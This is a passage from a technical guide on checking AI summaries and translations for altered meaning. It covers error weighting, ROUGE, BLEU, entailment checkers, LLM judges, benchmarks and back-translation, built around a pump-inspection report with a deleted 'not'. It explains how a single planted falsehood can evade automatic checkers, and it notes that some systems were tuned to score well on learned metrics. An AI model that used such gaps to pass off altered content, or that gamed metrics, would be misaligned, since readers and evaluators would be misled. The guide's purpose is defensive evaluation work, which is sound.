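The smooth version wins, although the engineer who reads it will believe that the inspector has retested the new pumps.

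Raising the weight of a major error to 10 points, as the MQM standard recommends, would reverse the ranking in this case, but a faithful translation with eleven minor errors would still lose to one with a single major error. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. The exact weight may not matter much for comparing systems, since counting only the major errors ranked them in almost the same order. But none of those systems was designed to deceive, whereas an adversary can alter the most important sentence and polish all the others.

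Averaging makes the problem worse in long documents. One major error in 100 otherwise perfect segments gives a score of 0.05, where lower is better. The best human translation from English to German in the study scored 0.75, so the altered document would appear far better than honest professional work.

### A separate rule for critical content

Some versions of MQM have an additional severity level, critical, for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. The standard recommends 100 points for each critical error. Freitag and colleagues dropped this level because its definition depends on context, and they expected annotators of general text to disagree about it. This objection is weaker when an evaluator has a key-content list, because they have already decided what the text is for.

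However, even a critical error worth 100 points adds only 0.1 to the average score of a 1,000-segment document. A better remedy is a pass-or-fail rule separate from the score. Before reading any output, the evaluator marks certain points on the list as critical. However well the rest is written, an output fails if it omits or reverses a critical point, or if it changes how certain the point is or who vouches for it.

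For the engineer, the operator's claim and the missing retest are both critical. The smooth translation fails, while the clumsy one passes and goes to an editor. Outputs A, B and C all fail. The evaluator should report which point caused each failure, because C leaves out one point and A invents a retest, and these errors may need different responses.

The rule becomes too strict if an evaluator marks every detail as critical, because most faithful summaries will then fail and the false alarms will make the results useless. To test each point, the evaluator can imagine a reader acting on an output that omits it. If the reader would act the same way, the point can stay on the list without being marked critical.

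### Why severity should follow consequences

The second part of the Georgetown and Washington study shows how much damage a small error can do. Participants watched one of the animated videos, in which the car approaches either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT. Some read a version that named the correct sign, and others read one in which the researchers had changed it to the wrong sign. All of them then had to identify the sign from their memory of the video.

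Among the 328 people analyzed, 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. Some people would have been wrong anyway, so the difference of about 39 percentage points measures the harm better than the 55% who answered wrongly after the misleading summary.

FRANK would classify the changed sign and a mistake about a background billboard as the same type of error. TecnoAndroid reports that 90% of the summaries in the first part of the study contained errors about secondary details such as billboards. A wrong billboard would rarely matter to an insurer, but a wrong sign could change who appears to be at fault. An evaluator can tell these errors apart only by asking what the reader will use the summary to decide. The National quotes Eiger's concern that police departments may be using AI to summarise videos without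 rigorous testing.

Telling participants that an AI had written the summary didn't help much. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the people told this identified the sign correctly, compared with 43.4% of those told that a human transcriber had written it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *First Impressions* (2026) reports something similar for AI summaries of user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat an error as less severe just because readers will know that a machine wrote the text.

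The size of the memory effect is less certain. The experiment tested one detail of a short animation, and an earlier experiment found a smaller effect. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) covers a study in which a misleading summary raised false memories only slightly and not reliably, while a chatbot that inserted false details into a conversation had a larger effect. Also, most people who read a summary haven't seen the source, so they have no memory of it to check the summary against.

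The same effect could mislead evaluators, even though they see the source. Volný points out that someone who reads a faulty summary before going back to the original may already remember the original differently. An evaluator who writes the key-content list first can compare the output with the list and the source instead of relying on memory.

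## Checking a summary for claims the source does not support

A key-content list shows whether a summary has dropped or changed something important. It is less useful for finding additions, because an invented statement may concern something that is not on the list. To find additions, an evaluator checks each statement in the summary against the source.

Many evaluations still start with a cheaper check that never looks at the source.

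### Word overlap

ROUGE-1 compares the single words of a summary with those of a reference. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the 17-word reference for the pump report is "Two of nine pumps failed; the operator says both were replaced, but they have not been retested." One summary copies it but deletes "not". Another paraphrases it faithfully: "Nine were tested; two did not pass. Replacements are reported by the operator but have had no new test."

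| Summary | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without "not" | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 19 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 16/36 = 0.44 |

The false summary gets a nearly perfect score. The paraphrase shares only "nine", "were", "two", "not", "the", "operator", "but" and "have" with the reference. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems first, so that "replacements" matches "replaced", but this raises the paraphrase's score only to 0.50. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, performs worse. It gives the false summary 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.06, because the only pair the paraphrase shares with the reference is "the operator".

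No pass mark can fix this, since any mark low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the version missing "not". ROUGE can't show whether a summary is faithful, but it can still show that a system has stopped producing summaries at all, as it did for the badly balanced spun models.

### From a summary to a verdict

A check against the source usually has four steps.

In the first step, a person or a language model splits the summary into claims, each written as a statement that makes sense on its own. Output A ("Two of nine pumps failed, and the replacements passed a retest") looks like two claims but contains three, because "the replacements" implies that someone replaced the failed pumps. If the splitting step misses the third claim, no later step will check it.

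The second step is to find the evidence. The pump report is short enough to use whole. With a long source, software typically picks out the passages most similar to each claim. It can miss the supporting passage, which makes a faithful claim look unsupported. It can also find a passage on page 3 saying that the pumps passed a retest but miss one on page 40 withdrawing the result, which makes a misleading claim look supported.

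The third step tests whether the evidence entails the claim, and the fourth combines the results into a verdict on the whole summary. The table shows the first three steps for the pump outputs.

| Output | Claim | Evidence in the source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Two of the nine pumps failed the test | "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed" | Yes |
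| A and B | The two failed pumps have been replaced | "The operator says both have been replaced" | Only as the operator's word |
| A | The replacements passed a retest | "The inspector has not retested them" | No |
| C | Seven of the nine pumps passed the test | "Nine pumps at the plant were tested and two failed" | Yes, by subtraction |
| C | The operator says the other two have been replaced | "The operator says both have been replaced" | Yes |

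Output A fails, and output C passes despite its omission. A checker built on the standard definition of entailment tends to accept B. An evaluator who wants to catch B has to cover this case in the instructions, for example by asking whether the source states the claim itself or only reports that somebody said it.

### Three ways to test support

Entailment models are the most direct method. They estimate how likely one text is to support another. SummaC (2022) does this for every pair of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary. Its simpler version keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. Comparing single sentences works less well when the evidence is spread over several of them. For example, "The inspector has not retested them" neither supports nor contradicts a claim about pumps on its own, because the reader needs another sentence to know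 what "them" refers to.

AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer chunks of the source, which makes it easier to connect "them" with the pumps. It also keeps the best match for each sentence and averages the results. MiniCheck (2024) changed the training data. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) explains that people had labelled few examples, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write artificial ones. Some of these required combining information from several sentences. MiniCheck gives each claim a probability that the source supports it, and the evaluator decides how to combine the probabilities.

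QAFactEval (2022) uses question answering to check a summary. It picks out phrases from the summary, writes a question that each phrase answers, and then answers the question from the source. It scores how well the two answers agree and averages the scores over all the questions. For output A, one question might be "What did the replacements pass?" The summary's answer is "a retest", but the source doesn't contain one, so A loses points.

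B is likely to pass, because none of its phrases would prompt a question about who reported the replacement. C could even fail for the wrong reason, because a system that copies its answers from the source can't answer "seven" when asked how many pumps passed if that word isn't in the source. A deleted "not" may also go unnoticed. If the system overlooks the negation in the source, the question "What has the inspector retested?" could get the answer "both pumps" from the source as well as from the false summary.

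An LLM judge can handle subtraction and negation more flexibly. Alfano and colleagues found that judging one sentence at a time worked better than giving the judge the whole paragraph.

Some judges return a score computed from the model's probabilities. Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, describe two common versions. The first asks for a rating and weights each possible rating by the probability the model gives it:

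score = Σ p(rating) × rating

If the model gives "1" (supported) a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. This doesn't mean that 70% of such claims are faithful, unless someone has checked the scores against human judgements. The second version, GPTScore, prompts the model to write a good summary, then averages the log probabilities the model assigns to each word of the summary being tested. This tests support less directly, because a fluent but false sentence can be probable.

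Language also matters. Using GPTScore with an open model of only 3 billion parameters, the same study found average correlations with human ratings between 0.02 in German and 0.27 in Russian, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because the model was small and the ratings covered grammar and conciseness as well as support from the source, these figures are weak evidence about the best judges. They are still a reason to test a judge in the language it will be used for.

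### One false claim among many true ones

Many checkers report the share of claims that the source supports. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses this formula, where K is the number of claims:

faithfulness = (number of supported claims) ÷ K

Suppose a longer summary of the plant's annual report has 20 claims, and the only false one is that the replacement pumps passed a retest. It scores 19/20, or 0.95. A summary with two claims, one of which harmlessly misstates the month of the test, scores 0.50. The first summary is far more dangerous to the engineer. Anyone who wants to hide a false claim can also raise the score by adding trivial true ones.

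The alternative is a strict rule, under which a summary fails if any claim fails. The summary's score is then the lowest of its claims' scores instead of their average. This rule catches the false retest, but it also causes more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims and these mistakes are independent, about 64% of entirely faithful summaries with 20 claims would fail (1 − 0.95^20).

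Neither number is much use as a final verdict. It is better to have a person check each flagged claim, and to fail the summary only if that person confirms a serious error. The average can then be used to compare systems, where a single missed claim matters less.

### How well current checkers find natural errors

The most useful tests of methods for detecting unsupported claims contain errors that models made while trying to summarize accurately. Benchmarks such as SummEdits instead use errors inserted deliberately.

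Most results come as balanced accuracy. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in terms of hits and false alarms is:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 100% − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

Guessing gives 50%, and so does flagging everything. An ordinary accuracy score would reward a checker that flagged nothing whenever errors were rare.

LLM-AggreFact is the main public benchmark. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 collections, and each claim has a source text and a human label. Some claims come from summaries and others from answers to questions. The leaderboard weights every collection equally. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on 15 November 2026 was 79.5%, for nimble-v4-max, a model that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The next five systems scored between 77.8% and 79.0%.

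Hobbs and Hinson report a score of 79.51% for GauntletScore, a product sold by the company they founded. They keep its code and the names of its component models secret, so nobody else can rerun the test, but they released its prediction for each claim, so others can check the score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so they describe the result as a tie with the best published system.

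Progress has been slow. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* listed Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, at 77.6%, about two points below the best score 13 months later. Earlier, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranked a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck first, ahead of much bigger models, and attributed the result to MiniCheck's training data.

Results differ widely between kinds of summary, which the average doesn't show. The table gives results for the four collections that consist of summaries. GauntletScore asks two commercial models questions about each part of a claim and adds a third model unless both confidently find the claim supported. It counts a contradiction only if two models agree. The last column gives results for one of the commercial models working alone.

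| Summaries | Unsupported claims in the test set | GauntletScore: hit rate / false-alarm rate | Single model: hit rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, several sentences (AggreFact-CNN) | 57 of 558 | 58% / 5% | 37% / 3% |
| News, one sentence (AggreFact-XSum) | 273 of 558 | 85% / 35% | 75% / 24% |
| Interviews (TofuEval-MediaSum) | 172 of 726 | 58% / 9% | 47% / 2% |
| Meetings (TofuEval-MeetingBank) | 150 of 772 | 73% / 12% | 65% / 3% |

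The first row is the closest to ordinary use, and the results are poor. Each claim in this collection is a whole summary of several sentences. Most of the summaries are faithful, and the unfaithful ones typically have one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or an incorrect time. The single model caught 21 of the 57 unfaithful summaries, and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore also flagged about 25 of the 501 faithful summaries, so only a little over half of its flags were right. The six leading published systems had balanced accuracies between 63.9% and 67.8% on this collection, well below their averages.

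Part of GauntletScore's advantage came from checking each sentence of a summary separately. This explained eight of the 15 summaries that it judged correctly and the single model did not, according to an analysis by AI agents rather than people. The rest of the system made little difference. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0%, while the third model, a general-purpose one, scored 79.6% on its own with one plain instruction. That difference is well within the margin of error.

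Agreement between models was more useful for deciding which claims needed the least checking. When both commercial models were confident that the source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. This happened for only a fifth of the claims, but an evaluator with limited time could reasonably give those the least attention. None of the claims were written to deceive the models, so this accuracy may not hold for claims that are.

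### Harder cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* from difficult summaries. They chose 75 short passages on which existing checkers often disagreed, each with summaries by ten language models. Eleven annotators marked the error spans and labeled an error "unwanted" if it was clear and harmful, "benign" if it was absent from the source but true or sensible, and "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it.

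The best checker, which used GPT-4o to check the summary claim by claim, reached a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%. When prompted to check the whole summary at once, GPT-4o scored 52% to 56%. Bao and colleagues analysed the mistakes of 13 checkers. For nine of these checkers, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted errors that the checker had passed as faithful. These scores don't describe performance on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed most of the easy ones.

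That result seems to favour splitting, but Tamber and colleagues got a more mixed one. They compared both approaches on FaithBench and three other collections. These are the average balanced accuracies:

| Checker | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.5% | 71.2% |
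| GPT-4o | 76.6% or 77.4%, depending on the prompt | 73.0% |
| o3-mini | 75.0% or 76.2%, depending on the prompt | 72.1% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped the small models and hurt the larger ones. This is probably because a strong model can already find a wrong detail in a short summary, while splitting gives it more chances to raise a false alarm and may distort the claims. But the language models also had different prompts for the two approaches, which could explain some of the difference. Splitting seems most worthwhile for long summaries, for small models, and when the evaluator needs to know which claim failed.

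Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI company Vectara, also improved judges' accuracy on FaithBench by showing them the nine other summaries of the same passage, with the human annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. Both figures exclude the benign and questionable cases, so neither is comparable with the 62.3% above. The method requires people to annotate other summaries of the same source first, so it suits an evaluator who has hundreds of summaries of one important document and can have people annotate a few of them.

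More recent results show that a checker's success also depends on how closely the test resembles its training data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested checkers on six tasks for which people had marked error spans. They scored the checkers by F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of errors found. The table gives the scores for flagging sentences in two collections of summaries.

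| Checker | FaithBench | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| AlignScore, large version | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| A model trained on RAGTruth | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The model trained on RAGTruth was excellent on new summaries from the same collection but among the weakest on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, performed much more consistently across the six tasks, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better. An evaluator should therefore test a checker on a sample of the summaries it will have to check before relying on any published score.

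### How far to trust the labels

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which contain errors. On FaithBench, annotators' agreement after discussion was 0.75 when counting only clear cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate category. Before discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of the annotators were specialists.

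Human labels are also consistently biased towards leniency. Under most benchmarks' rules, one unsupported statement makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators were accepting summaries that were mostly right. They had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared each summary's human label with both the average and the lowest of its sentence verdicts.

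If annotators had applied the strict rule, the lowest verdict should have predicted their labels better than the average did. Instead, the average predicted them better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Model errors could also explain this, because a single false alarm changes the lowest verdict much more than the average. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences, and found that the models made few enough mistakes for the test to remain valid.

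In one benchmark, 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. In the other three, 2% to 14% did. An annotator reviewed samples from all four benchmarks and found that 61 of 78 rejected sentences were unfaithful.

A strict checker loses points when it finds a real error in a summary labelled faithful, while a lenient checker gains points by missing it. A checker's leaderboard position therefore partly reflects how well its judgments match those of the hurried readers who labelled the summaries. An evaluator looking for a single planted falsehood needs a stricter checker than one chosen by leaderboard position.

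Huang and Lane's results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Across all six tasks, GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped with 75% of the marked error spans. When they asked a newer model, GPT-5.4, to explain the missed spans, it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. A language model may be biased towards another from the same company, and nobody checked its answers by hand. Most of the remaining misses were overgeneralisations and small unsupported details.

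### True statements that misreport the source

A summary can be unfaithful because it corrects an error in its source. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage says that water has a smell. A summary saying that water is odourless would be true, but it would misreport the passage.

Readers often need to know about the source's mistakes. If a witness gave the wrong time for an accident and a summary corrects it without noting the change, an insurer reading the summary loses evidence about how far to believe the rest of the statement.

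In *Harmful Factuality* (EACL 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models do this. They replaced names and similar details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones. In their example, Confucius becomes a US philosopher of the Civil War period. They then asked models to summarize each text and recorded whether the summary contained the false detail, the original, both or neither.

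With one method of choosing false details, GPT-4.1 restored the original detail in 5.9% of cases. The rate is low mainly because 82% of the altered details didn't appear in the summary in either form. When a detail did appear, GPT-4.1 gave only the original form about a third of the time. With the second method, in which a language model chose more plausible substitutes, that share fell to about one in eight.

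Larger models within the same family generally made more corrections, presumably because they contain more knowledge. Llama models restored 1.9% of the altered details at 1 billion parameters and 4.8% at 8 billion. The highest rate, 7.7%, came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model, so size isn't the whole explanation. The position of a detail in the text also mattered. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the altered details in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last.

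These rates may be somewhat too high, because a name can occur several times in a text and a model could have copied the original from a place where it was left unchanged. When Li and colleagues excluded repeated names in a test of GPT-4o with the second method, the correction rate for the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7%.

The study tested models that write summaries, but the same knowledge could mislead a model that judges them. Given the altered text about Confucius, a judge might wrongly pass a summary that calls him Chinese, because that is true, and wrongly flag one that repeats the text's error, because that is false.

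FaithBench offers some evidence that judges make the first mistake. Annotators labelled the worst fault in 84 of its summaries as benign, meaning that the added content was true or sensible but not in the source. The judge in Tamber and colleagues' study called 51 of these summaries consistent with the source, even though it had annotated examples and could answer "benign". It did the same for only 84 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors. A preference for true statements could explain this difference, but benign additions may also be harder to spot because they are often close to what the source implies.

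Li and colleagues found that telling models to use only the given text roughly halved the corrections by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The same instruction is worth including in a judge's prompt, though they didn't test it there. A more reliable precaution is to make the judge quote the words in the source that support each claim. A judge that passes "Chinese philosopher", for example, would find no such words to quote. Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the source, and a person can check whether it supports the claim.

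The risk is small for the pump report, because no model has prior knowledge of nine pumps at an unnamed plant. It is greater for sources about well-known people, companies and events. For these, an evaluator should check separately whether each claim is in the source and whether it is true. If the source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error and attributes it to the source. Any correction belongs in a note clearly marked as separate from the summary.

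## Checking a translation against its source

A translation should carry over everything in its source, so one that leaves out the last sentence of the pump report is wrong for every reader. But few people can compare the two texts, because the reader usually can't read the source and the person who ordered the translation often can't read the result. Oksanen (2026) points out in *INVAR-Agri*, a study of farm machinery manuals, that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, each of whom reads one of the languages and understands the machine.

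### One score for a whole segment

BLEU, long the standard score for translations, avoids the problem by comparing the translation with a reference translation instead of the source. It calculates the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference (p1), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (p2 to p4). A penalty lowers the score of any translation shorter than the reference.

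BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The table shows scores for the two earlier English translations of the pump report, the smooth one that lacks "not" and the clumsy but faithful one. The reference is the report's usual wording, which ends "The inspector has not retested them." Capitalization and punctuation don't affect the counts.

| Translation | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
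|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, altered | 22/22 | 20/21 | 18/20 | 17/19 | 0.96 | 89 |
| Clumsy, faithful | 18/28 | 9/27 | 4/26 | 1/25 | 1 | 19 |

Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET represents the source, the translation and a reference translation as lists of numbers and predicts a rating from them. It was trained on scores from 0 to 100 that people, mostly non-experts, gave to translations at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. A related model, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

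MetricX-25 can score a translation with or without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built it from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model. It receives the names of the two languages, the source, the translation and any reference. They trained it first on the 0-to-100 ratings, then on a mixture of those and MQM scores, with a label in the input to indicate which kind of score to predict. They also added artificial bad translations to the training data, such as ones with missing content and fluent ones unrelated to the source.

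These metrics handle paraphrase much better than BLEU does, but each rating they are trained on covers a whole segment, which can now be a paragraph. Even a metric that predicted MQM scores perfectly could penalize a few clumsy phrases as much as a dropped "not", because MQM scoring can do the same.

Actual metrics are less accurate than that. Oksanen cites a 2021 test in which a strong reference-free metric missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. In a WMT competition the same year, systems had to detect critical errors such as a removed negation or a wrong number. The best English-to-German system reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the human labels. Newer metrics may do better, but predicting an overall rating is still a different task from finding one wrong word.

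### Marking the altered words

Suppose we add the sentence "The operator may run them for now" to the end of the pump report, then translate the report from English into German. If one altered translation drops "nicht" (not), readers would think the inspector has retested the new pumps. If another changes "darf" (may) to "muss" (must), they would think the operator must run two pumps that the inspector hasn't retested.

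Error span detection looks for the words that are wrong instead of rating the segment. xCOMET does this by labelling each piece of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and it also gives an overall score. GemSpanEval, the second system from Juraska and colleagues, writes out a list of errors. It uses a larger version of Gemma 3, trained on error spans that professional translators had marked, and works as follows:

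1. The model reads the source and the translation, with a reference if one exists.
2. For each error, it copies the wrong words exactly and adds a severity and an MQM category. For an omission, it copies the missing words from the source.
3. If the copied words occur more than once, it also copies enough of the surrounding text to show which occurrence it means. In one set of German translations, 21% of the error spans needed this.
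4. Software searches for the copied words and records their position.

For the second alteration, a good result would be the single word "muss" marked as a major mistranslation. An English-speaking evaluator can look the word up in a dictionary or ask a German speaker, who could answer in seconds. They can also see that the error affects a permission and fail the translation under the pass-or-fail rule for critical points.

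The dropped "not" is harder to mark because the translation contains no wrong word. GemSpanEval can copy "not" from the source to report the omission. xCOMET labels only the translation, so it would have to mark the words around the gap, such as "erneut getestet" (retested).

A general-purpose LLM judge can produce the same kind of list without special training if its prompt describes the MQM categories. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The prompt requires exact spans, or an empty list if the model finds no errors.

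The severity levels in that prompt are poorly suited to altered meaning. The prompt defines a critical error as one that prevents the reader from understanding the text, and a major error as one that disrupts its flow. "The inspector has retested them" is easy to understand and flows well, so a judge that followed the definitions literally might call the missing "not" minor. An evaluator should replace them with definitions based on what a reader would wrongly believe or do.

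According to *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a narrow list of error categories can make a model miss real errors, while a very broad one tends to produce false detections. For detecting altered meaning, it seems sensible to leave out style and punctuation and to name negation, obligation, numbers and attribution.

### How closely scores and spans match human judgement

The largest public comparison of these methods is WMT's yearly evaluation task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each. The organisers chose source texts that are hard to translate. Human annotators marked error spans and rated each segment from 0 to 100 for 14 of the pairs, and used MQM for the other two.

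The organisers compared scores with the human ratings in two ways. The system-level measure shows how closely a metric matches the human ratings on which of two translation systems is better and how certain that result is. The segment-level measure shows how often a metric ranks two translations of the same segment in the same order as the human rater, or ties them when the rater does. A perfect score on either measure is 1. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with references.

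| Metric | What it compares the translation with | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, a prompted GPT-4.1 mini | Source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1, which matches words by meaning | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Source and reference | 0.711 | 0.530 |
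| COMET | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Large language models were the best at ranking translation systems, but older reference-based metrics did better on single segments. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by this and could only partly explain it. Some of the translation systems had been tuned to score well on learned metrics. When the organisers left out systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The developers of the tuned systems were trying to build better translators, but an adversary could use the same method to make an altered translation score well.

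Sentinel-cand, in the last row of the table, is a control given only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it can't detect a missing "not". Yet on single segments, its scores agreed with human ratings slightly more often than those of GPT-4.1 or COMETKiwi. Apparently, much of what human ratings capture is visible in the translation alone, such as clumsy or garbled wording. A good segment-level result is therefore weak evidence that a metric compares meanings.

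Span detection had its own ranking. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) describes the metric, an F1 score that compares the characters a system marked with those the human annotator marked. Characters marked with the wrong severity get half credit.

All the participants used large language models, and Lavie and colleagues concluded that precise detection was still a problem. The systems fell well short of a second human annotator, and results varied widely between languages. On the previous year's data, Juraska and colleagues report average scores across three language pairs of 20.5 out of 100 for xCOMET and 20.3 for GemSpanEval. On Japanese to Chinese, a Gemma 3 model that had not been trained for the task did better than either.

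These scores can't be read directly as the chance of catching an alteration. Suppose an annotator has marked two major errors, the word "muss" (4 characters) and a garbled phrase of 36 characters. A checker that finds only the phrase gets an F1 of 95, while one that finds only "muss" gets 18, even though "muss" is the error that matters. The competition's scoring also excluded omissions that annotators had marked in the source, which may include a dropped "not".

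Human labels also limit the scores. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which two human annotators agreed with each other about as well as automatic systems agreed with humans. To avoid using human labels, they had a language model write 256 error lists for each translation, then trained it on the list that agreed best with the others. The model reached an F1 of up to 0.58 by their own calculation, which isn't comparable with the one above. Training on human annotations reached at most 0.47, and xCOMET scored 0.30. This is a useful gain for ordinary errors, but a subtle alteration that only a few of the 256 lists caught would probably be missing from the list the model learned from.

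WMT's 2026 edition moved closer to what an evaluator of altered meaning needs, with a new focus on judging quality in context (WMT, 2026). According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), the organisers now assess metrics at the segment level with a measure based on the size of the difference between two translations' scores. A metric can therefore gain by scoring a translation that reverses the meaning far below a clumsy one, provided that the human raters did so too.

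Entrants also had to identify segments with no errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents an entry that prompts GPT-4.1 mini in three passes, merges the errors it finds, and labels a segment error-free if none remain. Such labels could save reviewers a lot of time, but a wrong one would help an adversary, because reviewers might not look at that segment again.

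### Asking the same questions of both texts

Question answering, which QAFactEval uses to check summaries, can also check translations. A language model writes questions from the source instead of the output, then answers them from both texts. AskQE and TREQA are built on this idea. AskQE is meant for people who can't read the translation's language, so it translates the output back into the source language and takes the second set of answers from that version.

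A question reveals an alteration only if its answer differs between the two texts. "Has the inspector retested the new pumps?" reveals the dropped "not", because the answer is "no" in the English report and "yes" in the altered German text. "Does the operator have to run the pumps?" reveals the second alteration, because the answer changes from "no" to "yes". "What may the operator do for now?" misses it, since both texts lead to the answer "run the pumps".

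Without guidance, a model tends to generate questions about who, what and when, which often miss changes in obligation or certainty. An evaluator with a key-content list can write one question for each point, including whether something is required, allowed or only reported. Because these questions come from the source, they can also reveal points missing from the translation.

### Translating the translation back

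An English-speaking evaluator can also have the German text translated back into English (back-translation) and compare the result with the original. This needs no special software and lets someone who knows the subject do the checking, but the second translation can also change the meaning.

| German text | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "nicht" is missing | "The inspector has retested them" | The evaluator sees the error |
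| "nicht" is missing | "The inspector has not retested them" | The second translation has repaired the error, and the evaluator misses it |
| "muss" replaces "darf" | "The operator must run them for now" | The evaluator sees the error |
| "muss" replaces "darf" | "The operator may run them for now" | Repaired and missed |
| "muss sie nicht abschalten", a correct translation of "need not switch them off" | "must not switch them off" | The second translation has introduced an error, and the evaluator blames the German text |

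The false alarm in the last row is an easy mistake to make, because German "muss nicht" looks like "must not" but means "need not". Repairs are more dangerous than false alarms because a false alarm leads someone to check the German text, while a repaired error gives them no reason to check it.

Repairs happen because a translation model tends to produce likely sentences, so it may replace a garbled or altered sentence with a common one that resembles it. In one earlier study that Oksanen reviews, back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in instructions for a high-risk medicine more often than automatic quality scores did. In another, English speakers had to decide whether to share a Spanish translation, and back-translation improved their decisions more than the other three kinds of feedback tested. But in a third study, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident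 in their translations without making the translations any better.

### A back-translator and a checker trained on the same manuals

Oksanen's October 2026 experiment tests the effect of training a model on a company's own documents to help check translations. He used 12 operator manuals from one farm machinery manufacturer, ten for training and two for testing. He trained one copy of EuroLLM, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to translate 24 languages back into English, and another to compare the English text with the translation and report any difference.

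To test them, he planted 5,332 errors in the translations, one per passage. Some changed a number or a unit. Others replaced a word with its opposite, weakened "must" to "should" or "may", or removed a negation or a condition. He also used 2,016 unmodified passages and 432 with harmless edits, such as a decimal comma in place of a point. In place of a human reader of the back-translations, he used simple rules that counted an error as detected if the altered value or word appeared in the English.

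| | Back-translation: before → after training | Checker: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 97% → 93% | 26% → 85% |
| Changed units | 100% → 88% | 15% → 62% |
| Opposite words | 70% → 60% | 17% → 93% |
| Weakened obligations | 94% → 30% | 20% → 96% |
| Removed negations | 85% → 66% | 28% → 98% |
| Flags on unmodified text | 24% → 17% | 19% → 3% |
| Flags on harmless edits | 26% → 32% | 32% → 13% |

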